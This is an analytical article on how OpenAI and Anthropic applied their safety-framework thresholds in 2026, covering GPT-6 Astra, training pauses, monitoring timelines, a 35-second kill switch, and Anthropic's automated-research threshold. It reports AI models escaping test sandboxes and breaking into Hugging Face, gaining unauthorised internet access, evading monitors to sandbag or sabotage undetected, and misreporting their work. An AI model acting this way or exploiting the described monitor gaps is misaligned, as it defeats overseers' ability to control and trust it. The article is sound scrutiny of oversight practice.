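| Anthropic | 2023: "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fall behind | 2026: delay highly capable models if it is clearly ahead, or if every such rival is careful | Weaker |
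| OpenAI | 2023: only models scoring "high" or below after safeguards "can be developed further" | 2025: "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified suitable safeguards | Halt kept, standard less clear |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols" | 2026: release only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk; security conditions for development | Weaker on stopping, stronger on some security |
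| Meta | February 2025: "we will stop development" if it can't mitigate a critical risk | 2026: develop or deploy "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated" | Less explicit about stopping, stricter threshold |
| xAI | December 2025: deploy only if the model meets two numerical limits | June 2026: "will only proceed" if it determines that the risks are acceptable | Broader but vaguer |

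## What did OpenAI do when a model reached its highest threshold?

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model that reaches its Critical threshold until it has specified suitable safeguards. The company first had to apply this rule in August 2026, to GPT-6 Astra. It paused part of its work on Astra, held back its largest training run and wrote new security requirements. It then released Astra 27 days after first announcing that the model might be Critical.

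The case counts against the claim that developers lower their requirements instead of pausing, because OpenAI paused and did not weaken any written rule to release Astra. But it had never written a standard for Critical safeguards that it could have weakened, and it decided what the standard should be after it had the model.

### From a warning to a release

OpenAI said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests. It said it was introducing stricter controls, such as isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger encryption. It was also pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

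OpenAI followed the framework's rule on adding safeguards during development, which applies once a model is forecast to reach Critical. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the instruction to halt, because it paused only the work that fell short of the new controls, and the framework's wording can be read two ways. On a strict reading, if a suspected Critical model counts as Critical, all of Astra's development should have stopped until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that it specified one by listing the new controls, so the halt ended on the day it began.

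On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a larger slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behavior and its own safeguards. Many other research jobs were waiting for secure environments. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff would be unable to proceed with those jobs for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

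EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reported that Sam Altman presented the pause as keeping OpenAI's commitment to intervene when its models' capabilities outpace its ability to make them safe. The dates suggest that the framework was not the main cause. On 18 August OpenAI wrote about the two-week pause as if it were already over. If it was, the pause began by 4 August, before OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical. In September OpenAI wrote that the pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face and that it used the time to harden its training systems.

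On 28 August, after putting its new requirements in place, OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra. It formally declared Astra Critical four days later, on 1 September. OpenAI may simply have needed those days to finish its tests, but the halt clause did not formally apply until the declaration, so it did not stop any work.

OpenAI was fairly strict in applying the Critical label. One way for a model to qualify is to exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected systems, and OpenAI's main published examples cover one browser and one operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's protections when the browser opened a file, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary account full control. OpenAI could have tried to avoid the label by arguing that two systems are not "many", but it didn't. The label was less of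 a burden by then, though, because OpenAI had most of the safeguards ready.

### Which changes came from the threshold

The attack on Hugging Face and the warning about Astra came within weeks of each other, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model, helps to separate the changes caused by the attack from those due to the framework. After the attack, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. When it found that Astra might be Critical, it added further protections for Astra and similar models. The table sorts the main requirements by cause.

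| Requirement | Where it applies | Stated cost or time | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation for code that models write | Research jobs that run untrusted code | "Great cost and delays" to research, for all the security changes together | Attack |
| Network controls that keep a single break-in from opening a path to the internet | Higher-risk research jobs | Included above | Attack |
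| Monitoring of training and tests that use tools | Models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor | Alert within 30 minutes; roughly 20% more computing | Attack |
| Monitoring of all other use with tools | Astra | Same system | Threshold |
| Encryption and tighter access for saved copies of the model | Astra models | Not stated | Threshold |
| Alignment tests that can block internal use, then a period of restricted use | Astra models | Not stated | Threshold |

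OpenAI also said it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, citing both the attack and the Astra results. It is using its alignment methods at more stages, for example by training models to be more honest about what they have done and trying to discourage them from exploiting weaknesses in the systems that grade them.

In OpenAI's monitoring system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a problem. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The activity could therefore continue for about an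 hour after the system first detects a problem.

The 20% is a share of the computing that the monitored models use to produce their output. If the models used 1,000 hours of computing in a set of tests, monitoring would add about 200 hours. OpenAI says the figure varies a good deal from job to job.

An alert within an hour would have come well before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI replayed the records of the attack through the new system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their isolated environment. That was more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what this attack looked like when it expanded the system, and a faster attack would leave less time to respond.

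### A standard written after the model existed

OpenAI had almost sixteen months to write a Critical standard between publishing the 2025 framework and the warning about Astra. It also had a more specific signal in February 2026, when it first deployed a model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI prepared earlier for High than for Critical. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, it published the steps it was taking. In a later post on cyber resilience, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. In the weeks after the July attack, it defined the stronger security requirements for research under Critical, and in mid-August it was still moving work into compliant environments.

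The closest thing to a published Critical standard is a passage in OpenAI's post of 1 September, which sets two requirements for models with Astra's cyber abilities:

- Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or to attack well-defended targets from start to finish.
- The model must meet a very high standard of alignment, and safeguards must quickly detect and contain any harmful action it takes on its own. This applies inside OpenAI as well as after release.

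OpenAI published its standard on the day it declared Astra Critical, two days before the release. The standard includes no numbers. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI is supposed to choose a way of measuring each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" for it to meet, but its September post gives test results without thresholds, so a reader can't tell what result would have kept Astra from release.

In OpenAI's defense, a standard written in April 2025 would probably have missed some of what the company learned from the Hugging Face attack, such as the danger of relying on isolation alone. The new requirements came from experience, which fits the developers' first argument for revising their frameworks. But OpenAI could have written a rough standard early and revised it, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. Readers could then have seen whether the revision was stricter or weaker. Without an earlier version,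 outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI raised its safeguards to meet a standard or wrote the standard to match the safeguards it already had.

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. The 2025 framework allows this if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI said it believed they did. It relied on all three arguments the framework suggests: resistance to misuse, monitoring and restricted access.

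At launch, ordinary users could have Astra review code for security flaws but not write programs that exploit them, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* (2026). OpenAI gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak program. It warned that the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI accepted a less convenient product to get more protection, though perhaps only temporarily, since it said the launch safeguards would create more friction than it "ultimately" intended.

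Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation that drew on the July attack, Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its system card to say that the lack of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also cited evidence that the model can sometimes detect when it is being tested.

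Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI uses this kind of monitoring as its second layer of defense against a misaligned model, so one of the safeguards that justified the release had become less dependable.

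OpenAI responds that Astra mostly evaded the monitors when told to, and that it breaks security rules less often than Sol. This is evidence about what Astra tends to do, but the 2025 framework also covers what a model is able to do. If a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the framework's listed response is to require a safety argument that holds despite that ability. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks needing less reasoning and promises to keep investigating. It doesn't explain why the remaining safeguards would be enough if Astra tried to evade the monitors on its own initiative. To its credit, OpenAI published the finding on the day of the release.

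### The unfinished rewrite

In August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its framework, saying it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI did not see its stricter safety measures only as a response to the Hugging Face attack.

Before a model reached its highest threshold, OpenAI had already promised to update its safety framework. The update was late, and as of early December 2026 OpenAI does not appear to have published it. Critics of safety frameworks would instead expect a company to rewrite its framework just as a model reached the threshold. The framework also commits OpenAI to reviewing the text at least once a year, but not to changing it.

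No one outside OpenAI can therefore say whether the new framework will require more or less. The measures the company has announced since July mostly require more. For example, OpenAI now monitors training runs that use tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. This includes models that are High only in AI self-improvement, for which the 2025 framework listed only security controls. But OpenAI announced these measures in blog posts and a system card, so it could drop them without amending the framework or recording the change in a log.

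OpenAI still has not written a Critical standard for the framework's other two categories, biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement, so the next model to reach Critical in either could put OpenAI in the same position as Astra did. The most informative things to check in the new version of the framework will be whether it keeps the instruction to halt and whether it describes Critical safeguards for both categories in advance.

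### The September halt

On 20 September a research model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and got limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, and that this was OpenAI's second pause in three months.

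This time, the expanded monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going.

The halt went well beyond what the framework plainly required. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards aren't working, the framework requires it to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but not to stop work on other models. One could argue that a Critical model without working safeguards should not be in training at all, but nothing in the reports of the incident suggests that OpenAI reasoned this way.

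Most of OpenAI's pauses followed something that had already gone wrong. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. It restored limited access after building new tests and better monitoring. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. Only the 7 August pause, which covered Astra work that did not meet the new security standard, clearly began with a capability threshold.

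Public pressure may also have played a part, since OpenAI and its rivals faced growing scrutiny after their models broke out of test environments. The effect of that pressure is hard to separate from the effect of the incidents themselves. OpenAI had every reason to want to be seen acting, but it also lost research time to its pauses. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said halting its most capable models had hurt it competitively.

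### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI gave up its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to Astra, for a different reason, which was how the model behaved in OpenAI's own tests. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's account in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, because it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue without permission, and it sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

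OpenAI said this model was not one of those whose training it had paused earlier that month. The decision to hold it back is hard to attribute to the framework, because the quoted explanation mentions neither a capability threshold nor a missing safeguard. Altman described the decision as a normal business one, made because the model would not have been good for users. In November, OpenAI listed it among the models it holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards". Both descriptions can be true, since an assistant that lies about its work can fall short of safety standards and also be bad for users.

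Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for withholding the model and for being open about it. He also thought releases had become so frequent that the company could skip one without much harm. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, so it lost less than it would have by abandoning the work entirely. But he judged that Anthropic had a clear edge at the time with Claude Opus 5.5, which means OpenAI withheld the model despite a competitive reason to release it.

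### Safety cases and staged reviews

Around the time it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI described how it would make a safety case for training new models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Mowshowitz was unsure the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if the company fully carried it out.

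By November OpenAI had built part of this into its research systems. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes a service called Control Room, which works as follows:

1. A researcher starts a job, which receives an identification number. If a model will act as an agent in the job, OpenAI requires an approved safety case for it.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software running the model asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
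3. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room refuses all further requests. The model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds.
4. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks every request until it is working again.

The design doesn't depend on the research job to shut itself down, which matters if the model in the job is misbehaving. However, the 35 seconds begin only after someone or something has decided to intervene. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, how often it has used the system, or how many of those interventions were false alarms.

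OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages for a model: research, internal deployment and public release. OpenAI reviews the model's safety before it can move to the next stage. During research, models have no live internet access, and OpenAI tests the isolated systems by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, and it can reach more of the internet and the company's code and messages. At this stage, OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring.

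These reviews add a check during research, when the July and September escapes both happened. The 2025 framework concentrates on the decision to release a model. But OpenAI still judges its own work under the new process. The company says its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board's safety committee, so review by the group seems to be optional.

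OpenAI has since proposed that all developers demonstrate they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a set of shared capability limits. This is stricter than what OpenAI did with Astra, when it discovered that the model might have passed the threshold and then worked out which safeguards it needed. For the first shared limit, OpenAI suggests criteria that focus on how well developers can monitor their models, which it says gets harder as models become more capable.

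## What happened as Anthropic neared its automated-research threshold?

On 10 November 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI declared Astra Critical, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met its automated-research threshold. The threshold is the point where AI can replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Twenty days after the disclosure, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

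Until February 2026, Anthropic would have had to pause if a model passed this threshold before the company's security was strong enough to keep a state from stealing it. Anthropic has since dropped that requirement and rewritten the threshold.

### From one junior researcher to the whole staff

| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two separate thresholds: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating AI progress |
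| 3.0, February 2026 | Fully automating, or dramatically accelerating, the work of large, top-tier research teams |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or progress at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen without such help |

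In February Anthropic dropped the lower of its two earlier thresholds, which in 2025 covered a model that could do everything a junior remote researcher does. A model now crosses the threshold only if it can replace the entire research staff or double the pace of progress. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections that went with the lower threshold, but it no longer requires itself to make a written case that a model at that level won't pursue goals of its own. It recommends that every developer make a similar argument and expects to do so itself.

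There are now two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and under version 3.4 Anthropic requires all of the following:

1. It observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
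2. That rate is also twice the fastest it has seen without such contributions, measured over at least three generations of models.
3. Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as extra staff or computing power.
4. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The words "or expects" allow Anthropic to act on a forecast. This matters because a model's test scores reflect research done months earlier, so a doubling has already happened by the time the scores show it.

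### What it means to double progress

Anthropic gives an example of doubled progress. In a normal year, computing power might triple and algorithms might become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would mean making two years of progress in one, and since the gains multiply, the result would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). An 18-fold gain, though twice the usual size, would represent only about 1.3 years of normal progress.

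AI may speed up some kinds of progress and not others. If computing power still only tripled in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. That is three years of normal algorithmic improvement (3 × 3 × 3), so AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the pace of progress, because doubling the work that goes into research doesn't necessarily double the results.

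In October 2024, Anthropic used the same idea of two years of progress in one, but expressed it as a fixed figure, a roughly 1,000-fold gain in a year. In the 2026 versions, it instead compares progress with its own estimate of what would have happened without AI. This comparison fits the danger better, but no one can observe a year in which Anthropic's researchers worked without AI.

### The July revision

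Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) included only a comparison with the rate expected without AI. On 8 July, Anthropic added a second comparison with the fastest rate it had seen.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AI capabilities used to rise by 15 points a year. New ideas then become harder to find, so the next year's gain would be only 7 points without AI but is 15 with its help. In April this would have met the first condition because 15 is more than twice 7. Since July it has not been enough, because progress would also have to reach 30 points, twice the old pace.

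The revision therefore excludes cases in which AI has greatly sped up research but overall progress is steady or slowing. Anthropic explained that progress in such cases might well continue at the same pace, because whatever was slowing it could keep offsetting the help from AI. The company wants the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do even more of the work.

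This is a reasonable account of one danger. If capabilities improve at the old pace, researchers have as much time as before to test each new model and prepare for the next. But in the example, more than half of the progress depends on AI, so the people in charge may understand less of it, and a misbehaving model would have more chances to interfere. Anthropic has a separate threshold for sabotage by AI, and its own plan for that threshold is mainly to report on the risk.

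The revision made the threshold harder to cross. A case now has to pass two comparisons instead of one, and the last condition now requires a trend that "seems likely" to lead to greater acceleration, rather than one that "could". But the second comparison uses a rate that Anthropic has measured, so it is easier to check than the first if outsiders can see the data. Anthropic disclosed and clearly explained the main change, but did not mention the new wording of the last condition in the changelog.

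The revision took effect a week before 15 July, when Anthropic would assess its models for its next Risk Report. In the revision, Anthropic allowed itself to assess its models as of a date up to 30 days before it published a report. It also stopped promising to show the unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must now see that version, while the others get one with minimal redactions.

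### Below a factor of two

Anthropic published the report on 14 August, 30 days after the assessment date. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is. Its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models, so it had to rely more on other evidence.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the main finding that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but it thought its models had been a key reason the faster pace continued into July.

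If the public estimate was right, Anthropic had not crossed the threshold under either the April or the July wording, so the July revision did not change the result. But Anthropic was less certain in its private version of the report.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which the evaluator METR was able to read. Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

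Anthropic's public statement accurately summarized its central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and that Anthropic thought it might already have crossed the threshold. It is hard to see how disclosing this would have revealed a trade secret. Anthropic's policy calls for Risk Reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", and the private version met that standard better on this point.

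### METR's review

METR had reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about automated research once before. Anthropic had argued in its February report that the risk was very low. In May, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. After further exchanges, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

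On 5 November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), using the private report and a good deal of other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that calling the acceleration roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

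In Anthropic's example, an acceleration of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold. No one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart, so the calculation doesn't show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold.

METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about how much of the uncertainty over the threshold Anthropic should have shared with the public. METR did not accuse the company of reaching the wrong conclusion. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold in July. This is consistent with METR's view that a crossing was plausible, since something can be plausible and still less likely than not.

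The review also shows how much the burden of proof matters. From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic had to treat a model as past a threshold unless it could make the case that the model was far enough below it. An estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 could hardly have met that standard. Under version 3.4, a model counts as "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold, so a model doesn't count if Anthropic is uncertain.

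### Measuring the pace from inside

METR also measured the acceleration in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the project at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free access to its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

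METR concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The table shows how the estimate depends on the data and methods.

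| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Index scores since October 2025, compared with earlier | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same scores, across other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's estimate when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's main figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to tests than other companies do.

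The index also covers only tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also noted that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. This matters because the July wording of Anthropic's threshold calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained progress, not an ordinary or slow period.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it, but considered this figure very uncertain. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company would be making progress only about twice as fast,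 which supports Anthropic's warning about confusing productivity with progress.

METR's central estimates don't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. If the pace of progress has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). Anthropic was therefore still short of the first condition if it means that AI itself must double the pace. With the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one to meet the condition on that reading.

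But the third condition requires only that automation account for a "substantial" part of the doubling, which would make little sense if AI had to account for all of it. On a looser reading, it is enough for the pace to double mostly because of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. So people with the same numbers could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it because they interpreted the rule differently.

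METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the project, so it was not confident about this either.

### The missing evidence

Most of the evidence behind these judgments is secret. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could disclose the redactions, say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and freely share its main conclusions about the risk.

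Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement published in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that disclosing exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

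McCandlish's second reason is a good one. If Anthropic published the methods that had doubled its pace, its rivals could copy them, and the danger METR was describing would grow. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which redactions were necessary for safety. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if METR could not have published otherwise. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

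Still, without METR's access, the public would have known only that Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. Anthropic also invited METR in even though its policy did not plainly require it to. The policy makes a full external review mandatory only for highly capable models or at the request of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### The determination in the prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while METR finished its work, and it had to tell investors about the risks to its business. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus and quotes the changes:

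- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had occurred.
- On 2 November it added that it had failed to do so in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

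Anthropic said it based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. One day earlier, in the safety report on its new Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not believe the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to being able to replace its research staff. The determination and the report can both be correct, because a company can expect its next models to double the pace of progress before any existing model has done so.

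Anthropic made the determination without waiting for conclusive scores. This cautious choice is evidence against the charge that the company would always interpret its thresholds in its own favor. Anthropic had some room to argue otherwise, since METR's estimates ranged widely and the July wording had made the threshold harder to reach.

However, Anthropic had unusual reasons to be frank. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company relying only on its safety framework might have reached the same conclusion later, or reached a different one.

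Outsiders have little way to check the forecasts behind the determination. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts for future models, but Anthropic removed them, along with other material, from the public assessment.

### What the threshold required

The determination would probably have had much greater consequences under version 2.2 of the policy, which applied until February 2026.

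| Question | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| How secure must the weights be? | At least ASL-4, enough to stop a state from stealing them | No required level; Anthropic plans ambitious security projects and recommends roughly SL4 to the industry |
| What if the security isn't ready? | Interim measures giving the same assurance, or a pause, with an exception for careless rivals | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or every comparable rival is careful |
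| What if it is unclear whether a model has crossed? | Treat the model as having crossed | Anthropic decides whether it has |

The comparison is inexact because version 2.2 applied to what a model could do, while Anthropic's November determination was about its overall progress and future models. Anthropic might have argued that it hadn't yet reached the old threshold. But it was uncertain about Mythos 5.2, and the old policy would have required it to show that the model was far enough below the threshold. Karnofsky had seen no plausible way to reach the required security within two years without something close to a pause.

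Under version 3.4, Anthropic's plan for this threshold consists of the security projects, development logs, behavior tests and red-teaming from its February rewrite, plus Risk Reports that at least one outsider reviews. These measures are useful, and AI systems will search the logs for suspicious behavior by people or models, a danger that the old focus on theft did not address. But Anthropic had already begun two security projects by April and announced in October that it had met the red-teaming goal. It had planned this work before it met the threshold, so deciding that it had met the threshold required few new protections.

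Two further duties apply to highly capable models, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's November conclusion triggers them. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the *model* crosses the threshold, but in November the company concluded that its *overall progress* had crossed it. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". If Anthropic counts one of its next models as highly capable and leaves important information out of the public Risk Report, it must arrange a full external review. Given how much it removed from METR's assessment, such a model would probably require one.

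The other duty, to delay, covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop" as well as existing ones, so expected models may be enough to trigger it. But for the duty to apply, Anthropic would also need firm evidence that it was clearly ahead or that every comparable rival was careful. A clear lead is unlikely, since Dario Amodei describes American developers as rarely more than a few months apart. It is also hard to believe that every comparable rival was careful, given the break-ins by several companies' models in 2026.

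### Six weeks, or longer

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next frontier model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast collection of text and other data. Amodei said the company had raised the safety and security standards it had to meet before starting pretraining.

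Anthropic also described how it would use the time:

- It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.
- It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more research into similar environments.
- It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and was replacing outside software with its own.
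- It would check whether major new algorithms made models less safe or harder to monitor before using them in training.

Moving staff is a real sacrifice because many came from the teams that make Anthropic's models more capable. At the pace METR estimated, a six-week delay also gives up as much progress as about twelve weeks would have produced at the earlier rate. But Anthropic could withstand these losses better than most companies. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic had raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November.

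Anthropic's more direct response to the threshold is its 14-day wait before using a new frontier-advancing model to improve future ones. During the wait, Anthropic can still use a model it has cleared for internal use to work on security, alignment and safety. Amodei said the company might extend the wait, and he has proposed a longer one as part of a law covering every developer.

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If new models arrive about six weeks apart, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of capability research for about a third of the time until the next one. That would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. But researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so the slowdown would depend on how much better the new one was.

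### Required or chosen?

Anthropic chose to delay. Amodei called the measures "voluntary and unilateral" and said no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The conditions for a mandatory delay were probably not met. In April, Anthropic added a statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, but this did not oblige it to act.

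Even so, the threshold very likely influenced the decision. In his 5 November response to METR, McCandlish promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood against its policy together with "new steps" on safety and security. Most of the measures that followed also match parts of Anthropic's plan for the threshold, such as stronger security and closer monitoring. Public pressure may have contributed too, since Amodei had been calling for the industry to slow down while Anthropic was speeding up.

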